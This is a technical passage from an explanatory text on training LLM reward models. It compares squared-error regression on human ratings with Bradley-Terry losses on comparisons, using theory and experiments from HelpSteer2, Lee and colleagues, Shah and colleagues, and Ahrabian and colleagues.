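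Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the second part of the loss helps with this kind of filtering. They trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer, either with the full squared error or without the second part, and kept the top-scoring 30% of responses across 1,123 new prompts. With the larger model, the responses selected using the full loss had human ratings 0.118 points higher on average than those selected without the second part. Within a prompt, the full loss put 75.3% of pairs in the right order, slightly fewer than the 76.1% without the second part. To check whether the gain came simply from having an extra target, they also trained a version in which each prompt got another prompt's average rating. The full loss beat that version by 0.111 points.

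A score threshold may not carry over to new data. Six released models, three trained on ratings and three on comparisons, were each given a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a HelpSteer test set. For five of the models, the same threshold kept 26 to 35% of the other half but 46 to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may be because the HelpSteer2 responses are better, since stronger models wrote them. But differences between prompts also account for 34 to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores on HelpSteer2, and almost none of the variation in human ratings. Training on ratings penalises a model for scoring all of a training prompt's responses too high or too low, but the correction only partly generalises to new prompts. Even an accurate average score for a prompt can reflect how hard the prompt was as well as how good the responses are.

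### Raters share a scale

Averaging ratings makes sense only if a 4 from one person means the same as a 4 from another. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, response A is worth 3 and response B is worth 4. A lenient rater, who adds 1 to everything, rates A. A strict rater, who subtracts 1, rates B. A gets a 4 and B gets a 3, so the worse response has the higher rating.

If either rater had judged both responses, the bias would have cancelled. The lenient rater would have given A a 4 and B a 5, and the strict one would have given A a 2 and B a 3, so B would have led by one point either way. But a comparison cancels only a bias that affects both responses equally. A rater who likes long answers will favour the longer one in a comparison too.

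If the developer assigns raters at random, leniency acts as noise, and the average ratings over many raters are still 3 and 4. But few responses have many raters. If half the raters are lenient and half strict, using one random rater for each response reverses the order of A and B 25% of the time, and averaging three for each reverses it 11% of the time. More raters don't help if the assignment isn't random, for example if the lenient ones handle most of the coding prompts.

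HelpSteer had one rating per response. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate each response, added two more when the first three disagreed strongly, and kept the three ratings that agreed best. Each rater also scored both responses to a prompt, one after the other, so a rater's leniency largely cancels in the difference between the two scores. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round of collection to 0.791 in the final dataset, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

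Part of that rise came from removing annotations that disagreed. The team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations, including some where people may simply have had different preferences. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the reliability of the three-rater averages at 0.73, so about a quarter of their variance is still noise.

### The steps are equal

Squared error treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Raters know only that 4 is better than 3, and the size of the step can decide which response has the higher average. Suppose two raters each give response X a 3, while one gives response Y a 1 and the other gives it a 4. X has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. If the top rating of 4 is really worth 6 on the same scale, Y has the higher average, 3.5 to 3.

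Ordinal regression uses only the order of the levels. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model this way on 186,000 reactions of chatbot users to the responses they received. A language model sorted the reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). For each k from 1 to 3, the reward model predicts the probability $p_k$ that the level is above k, and the loss adds up the errors on these yes-or-no predictions:

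$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbf{1}(s>k)\log p_k+\mathbf{1}(s\le k)\log(1-p_k)\Big],\qquad R=1+p_1+p_2+p_3$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(s>k)$ is 1 if the level is above k and 0 otherwise. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score R is 2.7.

Peng and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't assume equal steps between levels. The score R does, because it is the average level when the levels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Squared error has the same average as its target, but ordinal regression also gives a probability for each level, in this case 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. A developer who thinks the top level is worth 6 can therefore recompute the average, which becomes 3.1, without retraining the model.

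The same idea works for comparisons that record how strong the preference is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) both use these comparisons instead of ratings of single responses.

Quantile regression replaces the average with a chosen point in the distribution of ratings. For the quantile τ, a number between 0 and 1, the loss for a prediction q is

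$$L_\tau=\begin{cases}\tau\,(s-q) & \text{if } s\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-s) & \text{if } s<q\end{cases}$$

With τ = 0.5, the best prediction is the median rating. With τ = 0.1, the loss penalizes predicting too high nine times as heavily as predicting too low, so the best prediction has only about a tenth of the ratings below it. A quantile reward model predicts several quantiles, so it can distinguish an answer that everyone rates 2 from one that splits raters between 0 and 4. Widening the gap between two adjacent ratings doesn't change which rating is the median. But the developer still has to combine the quantiles into one reward, and averaging them makes the reward depend on the sizes of those gaps again.

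### The scale has room at the top

Once most responses earn the highest rating, the ratings no longer distinguish good responses from excellent ones. Average coherence rose from 3.30 out of 4 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, as the models that wrote the responses improved. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, which Wang and colleagues attribute to so many responses being coherent.

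Noise also becomes bias at the top of the scale. Suppose raters score a response one point too high a quarter of the time and one point too low another quarter of the time. A response worth 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 still averages 3. A response worth 4 can't receive a 5, so its average falls to 3.75, and the gap between the two shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The noise in the second response's ratings averages −0.25, whereas the model of Lee and colleagues requires it to average zero.

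A finer scale lets raters record smaller differences, if they can use the extra steps consistently. Averaging several ratings also produces values between the whole numbers, but it can't recover a difference that every rater rounds away. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings per response from each of two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and still found ties in 27% and 36% of pairs, respectively. People, too, often prefer one of two responses with equal ratings.

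### Scores outside the rating range

The usual regression model can give scores outside the rating scale, because its last layer is linear and can output any number. For example, a model might have one feature, the number of sources an answer cites, and score each answer as 1 plus half that number. If the training answers cite between zero and six sources, their scores all lie between 1 and 4, but an answer that cites 20 sources scores 11. The loss would penalise that score only if the training data included such an answer with its rating.

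Developers can bound the model's output. WildReward's score always lies between 1 and 4, because it is 1 plus the sum of three probabilities. Developers can also rescale the ratings to between 0 and 1, pass the output through a sigmoid, and train with binary cross-entropy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists this loss alongside squared error for single ratings. The best prediction is still the average rating. A bound limits how large a mistaken score can be, but a poor answer with 20 citations could still score close to the maximum.

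## When comparing responses teaches more than scoring them

Take two prompts, one easy and one hard, and assume that a detailed answer to either is worth exactly one point more than a plain one. The easy prompt has three plain answers rated 4 and one detailed answer rated 5. The hard prompt has one plain answer rated 1 and three detailed answers rated 2. A regression model that knows only whether an answer is detailed will fit the average rating of each kind:

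$$\text{detailed: }\frac{5+2+2+2}{4}=2.75,\qquad \text{plain: }\frac{4+4+4+1}{4}=3.25$$

The model therefore learns to score detailed answers half a point lower than plain ones. A policy trained on this score would write plain answers, which are worse for both prompts. More data in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the two averages would stay the same.

Comparing answers to the same prompt gives the right value for detail, since 5 − 4 and 2 − 1 both equal 1. A regression model gives the same value if its inputs also include which prompt is hard. It can then fit all eight ratings exactly by starting from 4, adding 1 for detail and subtracting 3 for the hard prompt.

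The model learns the wrong value because it gives a lower squared error. As the previous section showed, squared error splits into errors in the score gaps between responses to the same prompt and errors in the prompt's average score. If the model adds one point for detail, every gap is right, but the average score is 1.5 too low on the easy prompt and 1.5 too high on the hard one, which gives an error of 2.25. If it subtracts half a point instead, the wrong gaps add 0.42, but the average scores move closer to the average ratings and their error falls to 1.27. The total is 1.69, which is lower than the 2.25 for the correct value.

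This happens only when the prompts differ in their usual ratings, the model can't tell them apart, and one kind of answer is more common on the harder prompt. If each prompt had two answers of each kind, the averages would be 3.5 for detailed and 2.5 for plain, and regression would find the right value even without information about difficulty. Real reward models take the prompt as input, so they can partly estimate how highly people will rate answers to it, and the problem comes from the part they can't estimate.

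### Two ways to fit the same ratings

Lee and colleagues study this problem in general. They ask whether a developer who already has numerical ratings should fit the ratings themselves or the differences between them. Published experiments had pointed both ways. Their central assumption is that the true reward has two parts:

$$r^\star(x,y)=f^\star(x,y)+b(x)$$

The reward model can represent f\* exactly, while b can be any prompt offset, including one the model can't represent. In the worked example, f\* is the extra point for detail and b is the difference in difficulty.

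The data consist of $N_p$ prompts with K responses each, all sampled from one fixed policy, which gives $N=N_pK$ ratings $s_{ij}$. Value regression is the ordinary method:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\big(f(x_i,y_{ij})-s_{ij}\big)^2$$

Value difference regression, or difference regression for short, fits the gap between every two responses to a prompt:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\binom K2}\sum_{j<k}\Big(\big[f(x_i,y_{ij})-f(x_i,y_{ik})\big]-\big[s_{ij}-s_{ik}\big]\Big)^2$$

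The offset b(x) appears in both ratings, so it cancels. The sum over pairs equals K times the sum of squared errors after subtracting the prompt's average error from each, so it can be computed without going through every pair. Difference regression is therefore squared error without the part for prompt averages, a loss that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used. For a linear model, it gives the same weights as a regression with a separate constant for each training prompt.

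### What the bounds promise

Lee and colleagues measure success by the error in the gaps, since a mistake in a prompt's average score doesn't affect which response ranks first. Their measure E is half the average squared error in the gap between two random responses to the same prompt. The simplest case is a reward model chosen from a list of M candidate functions, one of which is f\*. With probability at least 1 − δ, value regression satisfies

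$$E\le 2\varepsilon+\left(\frac{22F^2+4FR}{N_p}+\frac{18\sigma^2}{N}\right)\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

and, with at least two responses per prompt, difference regression satisfies

$$E\le \frac83\left(\frac{7F^2}{N_p}+\frac{12\sigma^2+8FR}{N}\right)\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$$

ε is the smallest average squared error any candidate achieves on the true rewards, including offsets. It doesn't shrink with more data, and the bound for difference regression doesn't include it. F is the largest score any candidate gives, R is the largest rating in absolute value, and σ² is the variance of the rating noise.

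The F² terms depend on the number of prompts, since rating more answers to the same prompts teaches the model little about new ones. The FR term matters when offsets are large, because ratings may then cover a much wider range than the candidates' scores. Value regression needs more prompts to shrink that term, whereas difference regression can shrink it with more responses to the same prompts. Because of the constants, difference regression has the smaller FR term only when K, the number of responses per prompt, is at least six, and its noise term is always larger. These are only upper limits, so six isn't a reliable threshold in practice.

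Lee and colleagues show that value regression can fail, using a problem like the worked example, with two prompt types and a better response that is less common on the easy type. The better response scores R/8 higher, and the easy type adds 3R/4. The only two candidates are the correct one and one with the order reversed. With $N_p$ prompts, value regression picks the reversed one with probability at least $1-e^{-25N_p/288}$, and then loses R/8 on every prompt. Difference regression makes no error with probability at least $1-(5/8)^{N_p}$. With 35 prompts, value regression fails at least 95% of the time, and difference regression fails in less than one in ten million runs.

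A small error in the gaps also has to translate into good choices. Regret is the true reward lost by taking the response with the highest score instead of the best one, and it satisfies

$$\text{regret}\le 2\sqrt{(C-1)\,E}$$

C is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the sampling policy's probability of producing the least likely response that some candidate could rank first. If p is at least 10% for every prompt, C is at most 10 and regret is at most six times the square root of E. For free-form text, any particular response is extremely unlikely, which makes C so large that the guarantee is almost useless.

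### When differencing throws away too much

With a linear model, neither method always has the better bound. The score is a weighted sum of d features, and, given enough prompts, the bounds up to constants and logarithms are

$$E_{\text{value}}\lesssim\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon_x d}{N_p}+\frac{\varepsilon_z d}{N_p^2}+\frac{(\varepsilon_a+\sigma^2)d}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2d}{N^2}$$

$$E_{\text{diff}}\lesssim\frac{\sigma^2d_C}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2d_C}{N^2}$$

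All four ε terms come from the linear model's failure to match the true rewards, so they are all zero if it can match them. The plain ε is the error that remains in the best linear fit, and the other three measure how that error affects the estimated weights. The part $\varepsilon_x$ is shared by all responses to the same prompt, so only more prompts average it out. The part $\varepsilon_a$ varies between responses to the same prompt, so every additional rating helps average it out. The worst single case determines $\varepsilon_z$, whose effect shrinks quickly as the number of prompts grows.

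The number $d_C$ counts the feature directions that vary among responses to the same prompt, and it is never more than d. A feature such as the prompt's length drops out because it is the same for all responses. The factor $\alpha_0$ measures how extreme the most unusual feature vector can be compared with a typical one, and $\alpha_C$ measures the same for differences between two feature vectors. In one of the paper's examples, only 1% of responses to a single prompt are detailed, and $\alpha_C$ is about 7 while $\alpha_0$ is about 2. In another example, where a kind of prompt is rare instead, the values are roughly swapped.

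Lee and colleagues also prove a sharper bound for value regression. When the linear model can match the rewards, this bound replaces $d$ in the noise term with a number no larger than $d_C$. If a tenth of the variation in every feature lies within prompts, the noise term for value regression is a tenth of the one for difference regression.

An example with one feature, detail, shows why. Suppose half the prompts attract detailed answers and half attract plain ones, but one answer in a hundred is of the opposite kind. With 200 prompts and eight answers each, about 16 of the 1,600 answers are exceptions. Difference regression can learn the value of detail only from comparisons involving those 16, because all the others are between two answers of the same kind. Value regression can compare about 800 detailed answers with about 800 plain ones. If the rating noise has a standard deviation of one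 point, the typical error is 0.27 points for difference regression and 0.05 for value regression.

That advantage depends on the two groups of prompts being equally difficult. If the prompts that attract detailed answers are D points harder, value regression underestimates the value of detail by almost D, and does better than difference regression only if D is less than about 0.27. With a hundred times as many prompts, both noise errors are ten times smaller, and the limit falls to about 0.03. More data reduces the noise but not the bias from the offsets, so under these assumptions difference regression eventually does better unless the bias is zero or the answers to each prompt never differ in detail.

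### The trade-off in experiments

Lee and colleagues test both effects in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight rated responses to each. A prompt is a random direction in five dimensions, and a response is a combination of three plus or minus signs. Only the first sign affects the true reward, and whether plus or minus is better depends on the prompt. For each prompt, the sampling policy favours either plus or minus as the first sign and uses the other with a set probability. They vary the typical size of the offset from 0 to 2, while the reward without the offset has a typical size of 1.

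This table gives the regret of value regression minus that of difference regression, so a negative number favours value regression.

| Share of the rarer sign | Offset 0 | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.7472 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| 10% | −0.0007 | +0.0033 | +0.0157 | +0.0592 | +0.1978 |
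| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

Choosing the first sign at random would lose about 0.84. Difference regression does no better than that when it never sees both signs on one prompt, because the comparisons then contain no information about the sign's value. At a share of 2%, it does nearly as well as value regression when there is no offset, and much better when the offset is large. At 50%, both signs are equally common on every prompt, so the offset no longer biases value regression and the two methods do almost equally well.

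How the two methods compare depends on how much the responses vary in the features that determine the reward. In a second simulation, with a share of 2% and no offset, the researchers shifted the reward from the second sign to the first without changing how they sampled responses. Both methods had a regret of 0.0003 when only the second sign mattered, because the policy varied that sign freely. As soon as the first sign mattered, value regression had the lower regret.

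A developer doesn't need to know in advance which case applies. Lee and colleagues also trained on a weighted mixture of the two losses and chose the weight by cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the prompts at a time and measuring the difference loss on them. This did about as well as the better of the two methods whenever both signs appeared. It failed at a share of 0%, where the held-out differences also contained no information about the first sign.

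They then compared the methods on language model responses. They collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets covering chat, mathematics, code and summaries, and generated 1,000 responses to each with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models and a third existing reward model, ArmoRM, rated the responses. The researchers fitted linear scores to the generator's internal features, using 800 training prompts with 2 to 512 rated responses each. For each of the other 200 prompts, they used the fitted score to pick one of the 1,000 responses, and measured regret as the difference between its rating and the highest rating among them.

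With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, its regret was 9.7% and 13.0% lower for the two Skywork models and 24.0% lower for ArmoRM. Lee and colleagues conclude that the better loss depends on how many responses per prompt are rated.

Sixty-four ratings per prompt is far more than human annotators usually give. HelpSteer2, for example, has two responses per prompt. A developer can collect that many ratings when a model does the rating, as in this experiment. The choice of raters may also have helped difference regression. All three were trained at least partly with the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves prompt offsets undetermined, so their ratings may contain larger arbitrary offsets than human ratings do. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from others.

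### What carries over to Bradley-Terry

These results concern squared error on differences between numerical ratings. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss. That loss also ignores offsets, but it uses only which rating was higher, so noise could affect it quite differently.

One of their experiments does use the Bradley-Terry loss. For competition mathematics problems, the researchers estimated how likely each possible next step was to lead to a correct answer. They trained reward models either on these estimates or on pairs made from them, then used the models to guide a search for solutions. With a linear scoring layer, the search solved 16 of 100 test problems when the model was trained on pairs and 15 when it was trained on the estimates. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. Each figure comes from a single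 search run, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The assumption about offsets limits the results for squared error too. Difficulty has to shift all responses to a prompt by the same amount. If detail is worth two points on hard prompts and nothing on easy ones, and the model can't represent that, taking differences doesn't remove the error. Lee and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of error in general. For C ≥ 2, $\varepsilon\le R^2/(32C)$ and $N\ge C\log_2M$, every way of learning from the ratings has some problem on which its expected regret is at least

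$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{C\varepsilon}+R\sqrt{\frac{C\log_2M}{N}}\right)$$

More ratings reduce only the part with N in it.

### Asking people to compare

So far both methods have used the same ratings. A developer who hasn't collected any data yet could ask people to compare responses instead, which they may do more reliably than rating them.

Bias is one possible reason. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares ratings and rankings in the setting Lee and colleagues use, where a method learns from a fixed set of prompts and judged responses. Its rating-based method uses the ratings directly as samples of the reward, while its preference-based method first learns a reward from rankings. The paper shows that each method's guarantees depend on how the theory models people's bias and uncertainty, and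 offers this as an explanation for successes such as InstructGPT. However, comparisons cancel only the biases that affect both responses equally.

Noise is the other reason comparisons can teach more than scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) provides direct evidence from seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experiments tested the argument that ratings are always at least as informative as comparisons, since anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by seeing which is higher. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers or to choose the larger of two. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

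| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors from scores | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
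| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People made fewer errors on every task when comparing than when scoring. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one, so the argument from converted ratings doesn't apply to human comparisons. Some of the time saved by comparing may come from giving fewer answers, because the times are for whole tasks and the comparison version showed the questions in pairs.

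The two tasks most like judging a language model's responses, taglines and search relevance, show some of the smallest differences between comparing and scoring. Neither task has a correct answer, so the researchers counted disagreements between participants instead of errors. The difference of 2 percentage points on taglines only weakly supports preferring comparisons when people judge writing.

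Even a more accurate comparison gives only one bit of information, so Shah and colleagues also work out how much more accurate it has to be. They consider d items with unknown true qualities and a budget of n judgements, spread evenly over the items for scores and over all pairs for comparisons. Scores have Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Comparisons follow Thurstone's model, in which Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ is added to the difference in quality before the person chooses. No quality is further than B from the average, the method knows B and $\sigma_o$, and n is large enough. The smallest achievable worst-case squared error per item is then

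$$\text{scores: }\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n},\qquad \text{comparisons: between }0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\text{ and }\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa=\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\big(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\big)$ and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The number κ is the variance of the result when the best possible item meets the worst. It is never more than 1/4, and it falls towards zero as that result becomes predictable.

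Both errors shrink at the same rate as n grows, so which method is better depends on the noise levels. The theorem guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if $\sigma_o<\kappa\sigma_c/\sqrt5$, which means the comparisons are at most about one ninth as noisy as the scores. It guarantees an advantage for scores only if the comparisons are at least 70 times as noisy as the scores. In the wide range between these thresholds, the theorem doesn't establish which method is better.

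Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for the Bradley-Terry model when a chain of comparisons connects all the items. The error again falls as 1/n, and its upper bound rises steeply as the spread in quality grows relative to the noise. This matches the earlier point that gaps are hard to estimate when one side nearly always wins.

Both theorems apply when each item's quality is estimated separately. A reward model generalises between similar responses, so the thresholds don't transfer directly, but the practical advice does. When Shah and colleagues fitted both models to their own data, comparisons gave more accurate estimates on the tasks where the comparisons had low enough noise. They recommend first collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers, and choosing comparisons only if their noise is low enough. Mathematics and code offer items with known answers,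 but for tone or helpfulness a developer would have to use agreement between annotators instead, as the researchers did for the taglines.

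## Experiments that train both kinds of model on matched data

The theory so far shows when each method should do better, but not how large the difference is in practice. To measure it, researchers have to train both kinds of reward model on judgements of the same responses. Most published models can't be compared this way because some teams collected ratings and others collected comparisons, from different annotators and on different prompts.

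Differences in data can easily outweigh differences between losses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues note that Llama 3 70B reward models trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80% on a hard part of RewardBench, while those trained on any of three older datasets, which included both ratings and comparisons, scored no more than 60%. Anyone who compared a Bradley-Terry model trained on an older dataset with a regression model trained on HelpSteer2 could easily mistake the effect of the data for an effect of the loss.

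Converting ratings into comparisons lets both losses train on the same responses, but it doesn't show which responses annotators would have chosen if asked to compare them directly. A fair test needs both ratings and comparisons from people who saw the same responses.

### One set of responses, two kinds of label

For each prompt in HelpSteer2, the same three to five annotators rated both responses, then chose the better one, stated how much better it was and explained why. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

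Wang and colleagues coded each choice from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), then averaged the three closest votes on each pair and rounded the result. They dropped pairs that rounded to 0 as too uncertain, which removed 22% of the data. For example, votes of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0. They dropped another 10% because even the three closest votes were more than two steps apart. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

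The comparisons mostly match the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But where two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons contain information that the helpfulness ratings lack. Some of that information may be less useful than it looks, because the guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise equal.

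The two training sets don't match completely. The regression models could use all of the roughly 10,000 prompts in HelpSteer2, including those with tied responses, but the Bradley-Terry models lost about a third of the prompts. The regression models also made two passes over their data, while the Bradley-Terry models made only one because a second pass made them overfit. Regression training therefore processed about three times as many responses and used three times as much computing.

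The annotators rated both responses just before comparing them, so their comparisons may also be more careful than usual. The experiment can compare the losses, but it can't show whether a developer should ask people for ratings or comparisons.

### RewardBench scores at 70 billion parameters

Every model in the experiment started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks in four categories, and each task is a pair of responses. Chat pairs good responses with bad ones, and Chat-Hard pairs great responses with good ones. Safety tests whether the model scores refusing an unsafe request above complying with it. Reasoning pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in mathematics and code. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

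| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, regular | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
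| Regression, then regular | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with weight extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Scaled, then regression | 92.2 | 98.9 | 84.9 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

The best regression model trained on ratings alone (93.0) and the best Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons alone (92.7) scored almost the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The regular loss ignores how strong each preference is, which could explain its lower score. But the margin loss uses preference strength and scored no higher, so how a loss uses it must matter too.

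Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here. For each setting, the researchers tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each run on RewardBench, and reported the highest score, so each figure is the best of about a dozen attempts at the test itself. Even without that selection, an accuracy of 93% on 2,985 tasks has a standard error of about half a point. The 1.2-point gap between the scaled and regular losses is more suggestive, but it too would need repeated runs to confirm. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents the follow-up dataset, uses the scaled loss for its own Bradley-Terry models on the basis of this result.

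Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. The regular Bradley-Terry model scored 2.1 points higher than helpfulness regression on Reasoning but about 4 points lower on both Safety and Chat-Hard.

These scores are hard to compare with those of models trained on other data. On the parts of Chat-Hard that people labelled, Wang and colleagues' best model came within 2.2 points of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading model at the time. On the parts that GPT-4 labelled, it was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind, probably because Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements. Part of Skywork's lead may therefore reflect agreement with GPT-4 rather than better judgement.

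### Regression first, then Bradley-Terry

The highest scores came from training on both kinds of label, one after the other. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on the comparisons with the scaled loss, which raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7.

Weight extrapolation, which moves every weight further in the direction the Bradley-Terry stage had changed it, added another 0.4. If that stage raised a weight from 0.100 to 0.110, an extrapolation factor of 1.52 sets it to 0.1152. The researchers chose 1.52 after trying more than two dozen factors, presumably by comparing benchmark scores, so this gain is the least reliable of the figures.

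The Bradley-Terry stage raised the model's score to 93.7, probably because of what annotators added when they compared the responses directly. Longer training doesn't seem to explain the gain. When the researchers kept the same loss but replaced the comparisons with ones derived from the helpfulness ratings, the model scored 92.9, no better than before the stage began.

A model trained in the reverse order, first with the scaled loss and then by regression, scored 92.2, below regression alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the starting scores, since Bradley-Terry scores can lie far outside the rating scale. For example, a response with a score of −15 and a rating of 3 starts the regression stage with a squared error of 324. Training by regression first avoids this problem because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between scores.

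Cleaning the data made at least as much difference as the choice of loss. When the researchers left in the 10% of pairs with widely spread votes, the two-stage model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also averaged all the votes on a pair instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3. The total drop of 1.4 points is slightly larger than the gap in score between the regular and scaled losses.

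They also checked for benchmark leakage after learning that 42 training prompts shared a seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt. Retraining without those prompts gave a score of 93.3, a small drop. Many of the matches were only stock openings, such as a request to act as a novelist.

### Forty smaller base models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap using the same two datasets with smaller models. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, they trained both kinds of reward model from each of 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. Their Bradley-Terry models used the regular loss. Their regression models predicted all five attributes, and the researchers chose the weights for combining them using the validation comparisons. The closest match to this setup among the 70-billion-parameter models is therefore 92.4 for regression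 and 91.5 for Bradley-Terry.

Regression scored higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 base models. Its lead averaged 13.1 points across all 40 and was largest for Falcon3-10B-Instruct, at 28.2 points. Bradley-Terry led by at most 2.6 points on the other three. This table averages the scores by model size and includes the 70-billion-parameter pair from Wang and colleagues for comparison.

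| Size of base model | Number of models | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 16.9 |
| 6 to 10.3 billion | 21 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.3 |
| 70 billion | 1 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 0.9 |

Ahrabian and colleagues write that the gap is much smaller for stronger base models, naming Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it, and suggest that it might close at 70 billion parameters. Their scores give this little support. The gaps for those two models are 10.4 and 15.8 points, one below the average and one above it, and the smallest base models in their pool have the smallest gaps.

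Regression scores improve by 14 points from the smallest group to the largest, as one would expect from better base models, but Bradley-Terry scores improve by only 3. Some Bradley-Terry models scored near chance even on Chat, the easiest category. The one built on Falcon3-10B-Instruct scored 53.1, when guessing would give about 50. Ahrabian and colleagues report more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry training, and scores this close to chance suggest that some of the training runs failed.

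The Bradley-Terry loss can work for models of this size. The Bradley-Terry model that ArmoRM is built on, also an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scored 83.6 on RewardBench after training on different preference data, while Ahrabian and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model from Llama 3 8B scored 60.9.

Too little training is one possible explanation. Bradley-Terry training took about 106 updates, from one pass over 6,766 pairs at 64 pairs per update, while regression took about 625, from two passes over the ratings. The highest learning rate they tried was also lower for Bradley-Terry, at 0.000005 compared with 0.000009. Their optimiser typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update, so at the highest rates a weight could move by about 0.0005 during Bradley-Terry training and 0.006 during regression.

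This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues used larger batches and made only about 53 Bradley-Terry updates, at lower learning rates. A 70-billion-parameter model may already represent quality so well that it needs only small changes to score responses well. Training the smaller models on more comparisons would test this. Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets might change the results for some of these models.

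How they picked checkpoints may explain a little of the difference between the studies. They chose Bradley-Terry models by accuracy on the validation pairs, which is sounder than choosing by RewardBench score but gives lower scores on that benchmark. Mistakes in RewardBench are a less likely cause, because three annotators relabelled 50 of the tasks that the ten best models most often got wrong, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 98% of them.

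These results favour regression for a developer with a small base model and only a few thousand labelled prompts. They are much less informative for a developer with hundreds of thousands of comparisons, which are easier to find than careful ratings.

### Training a policy with each reward model

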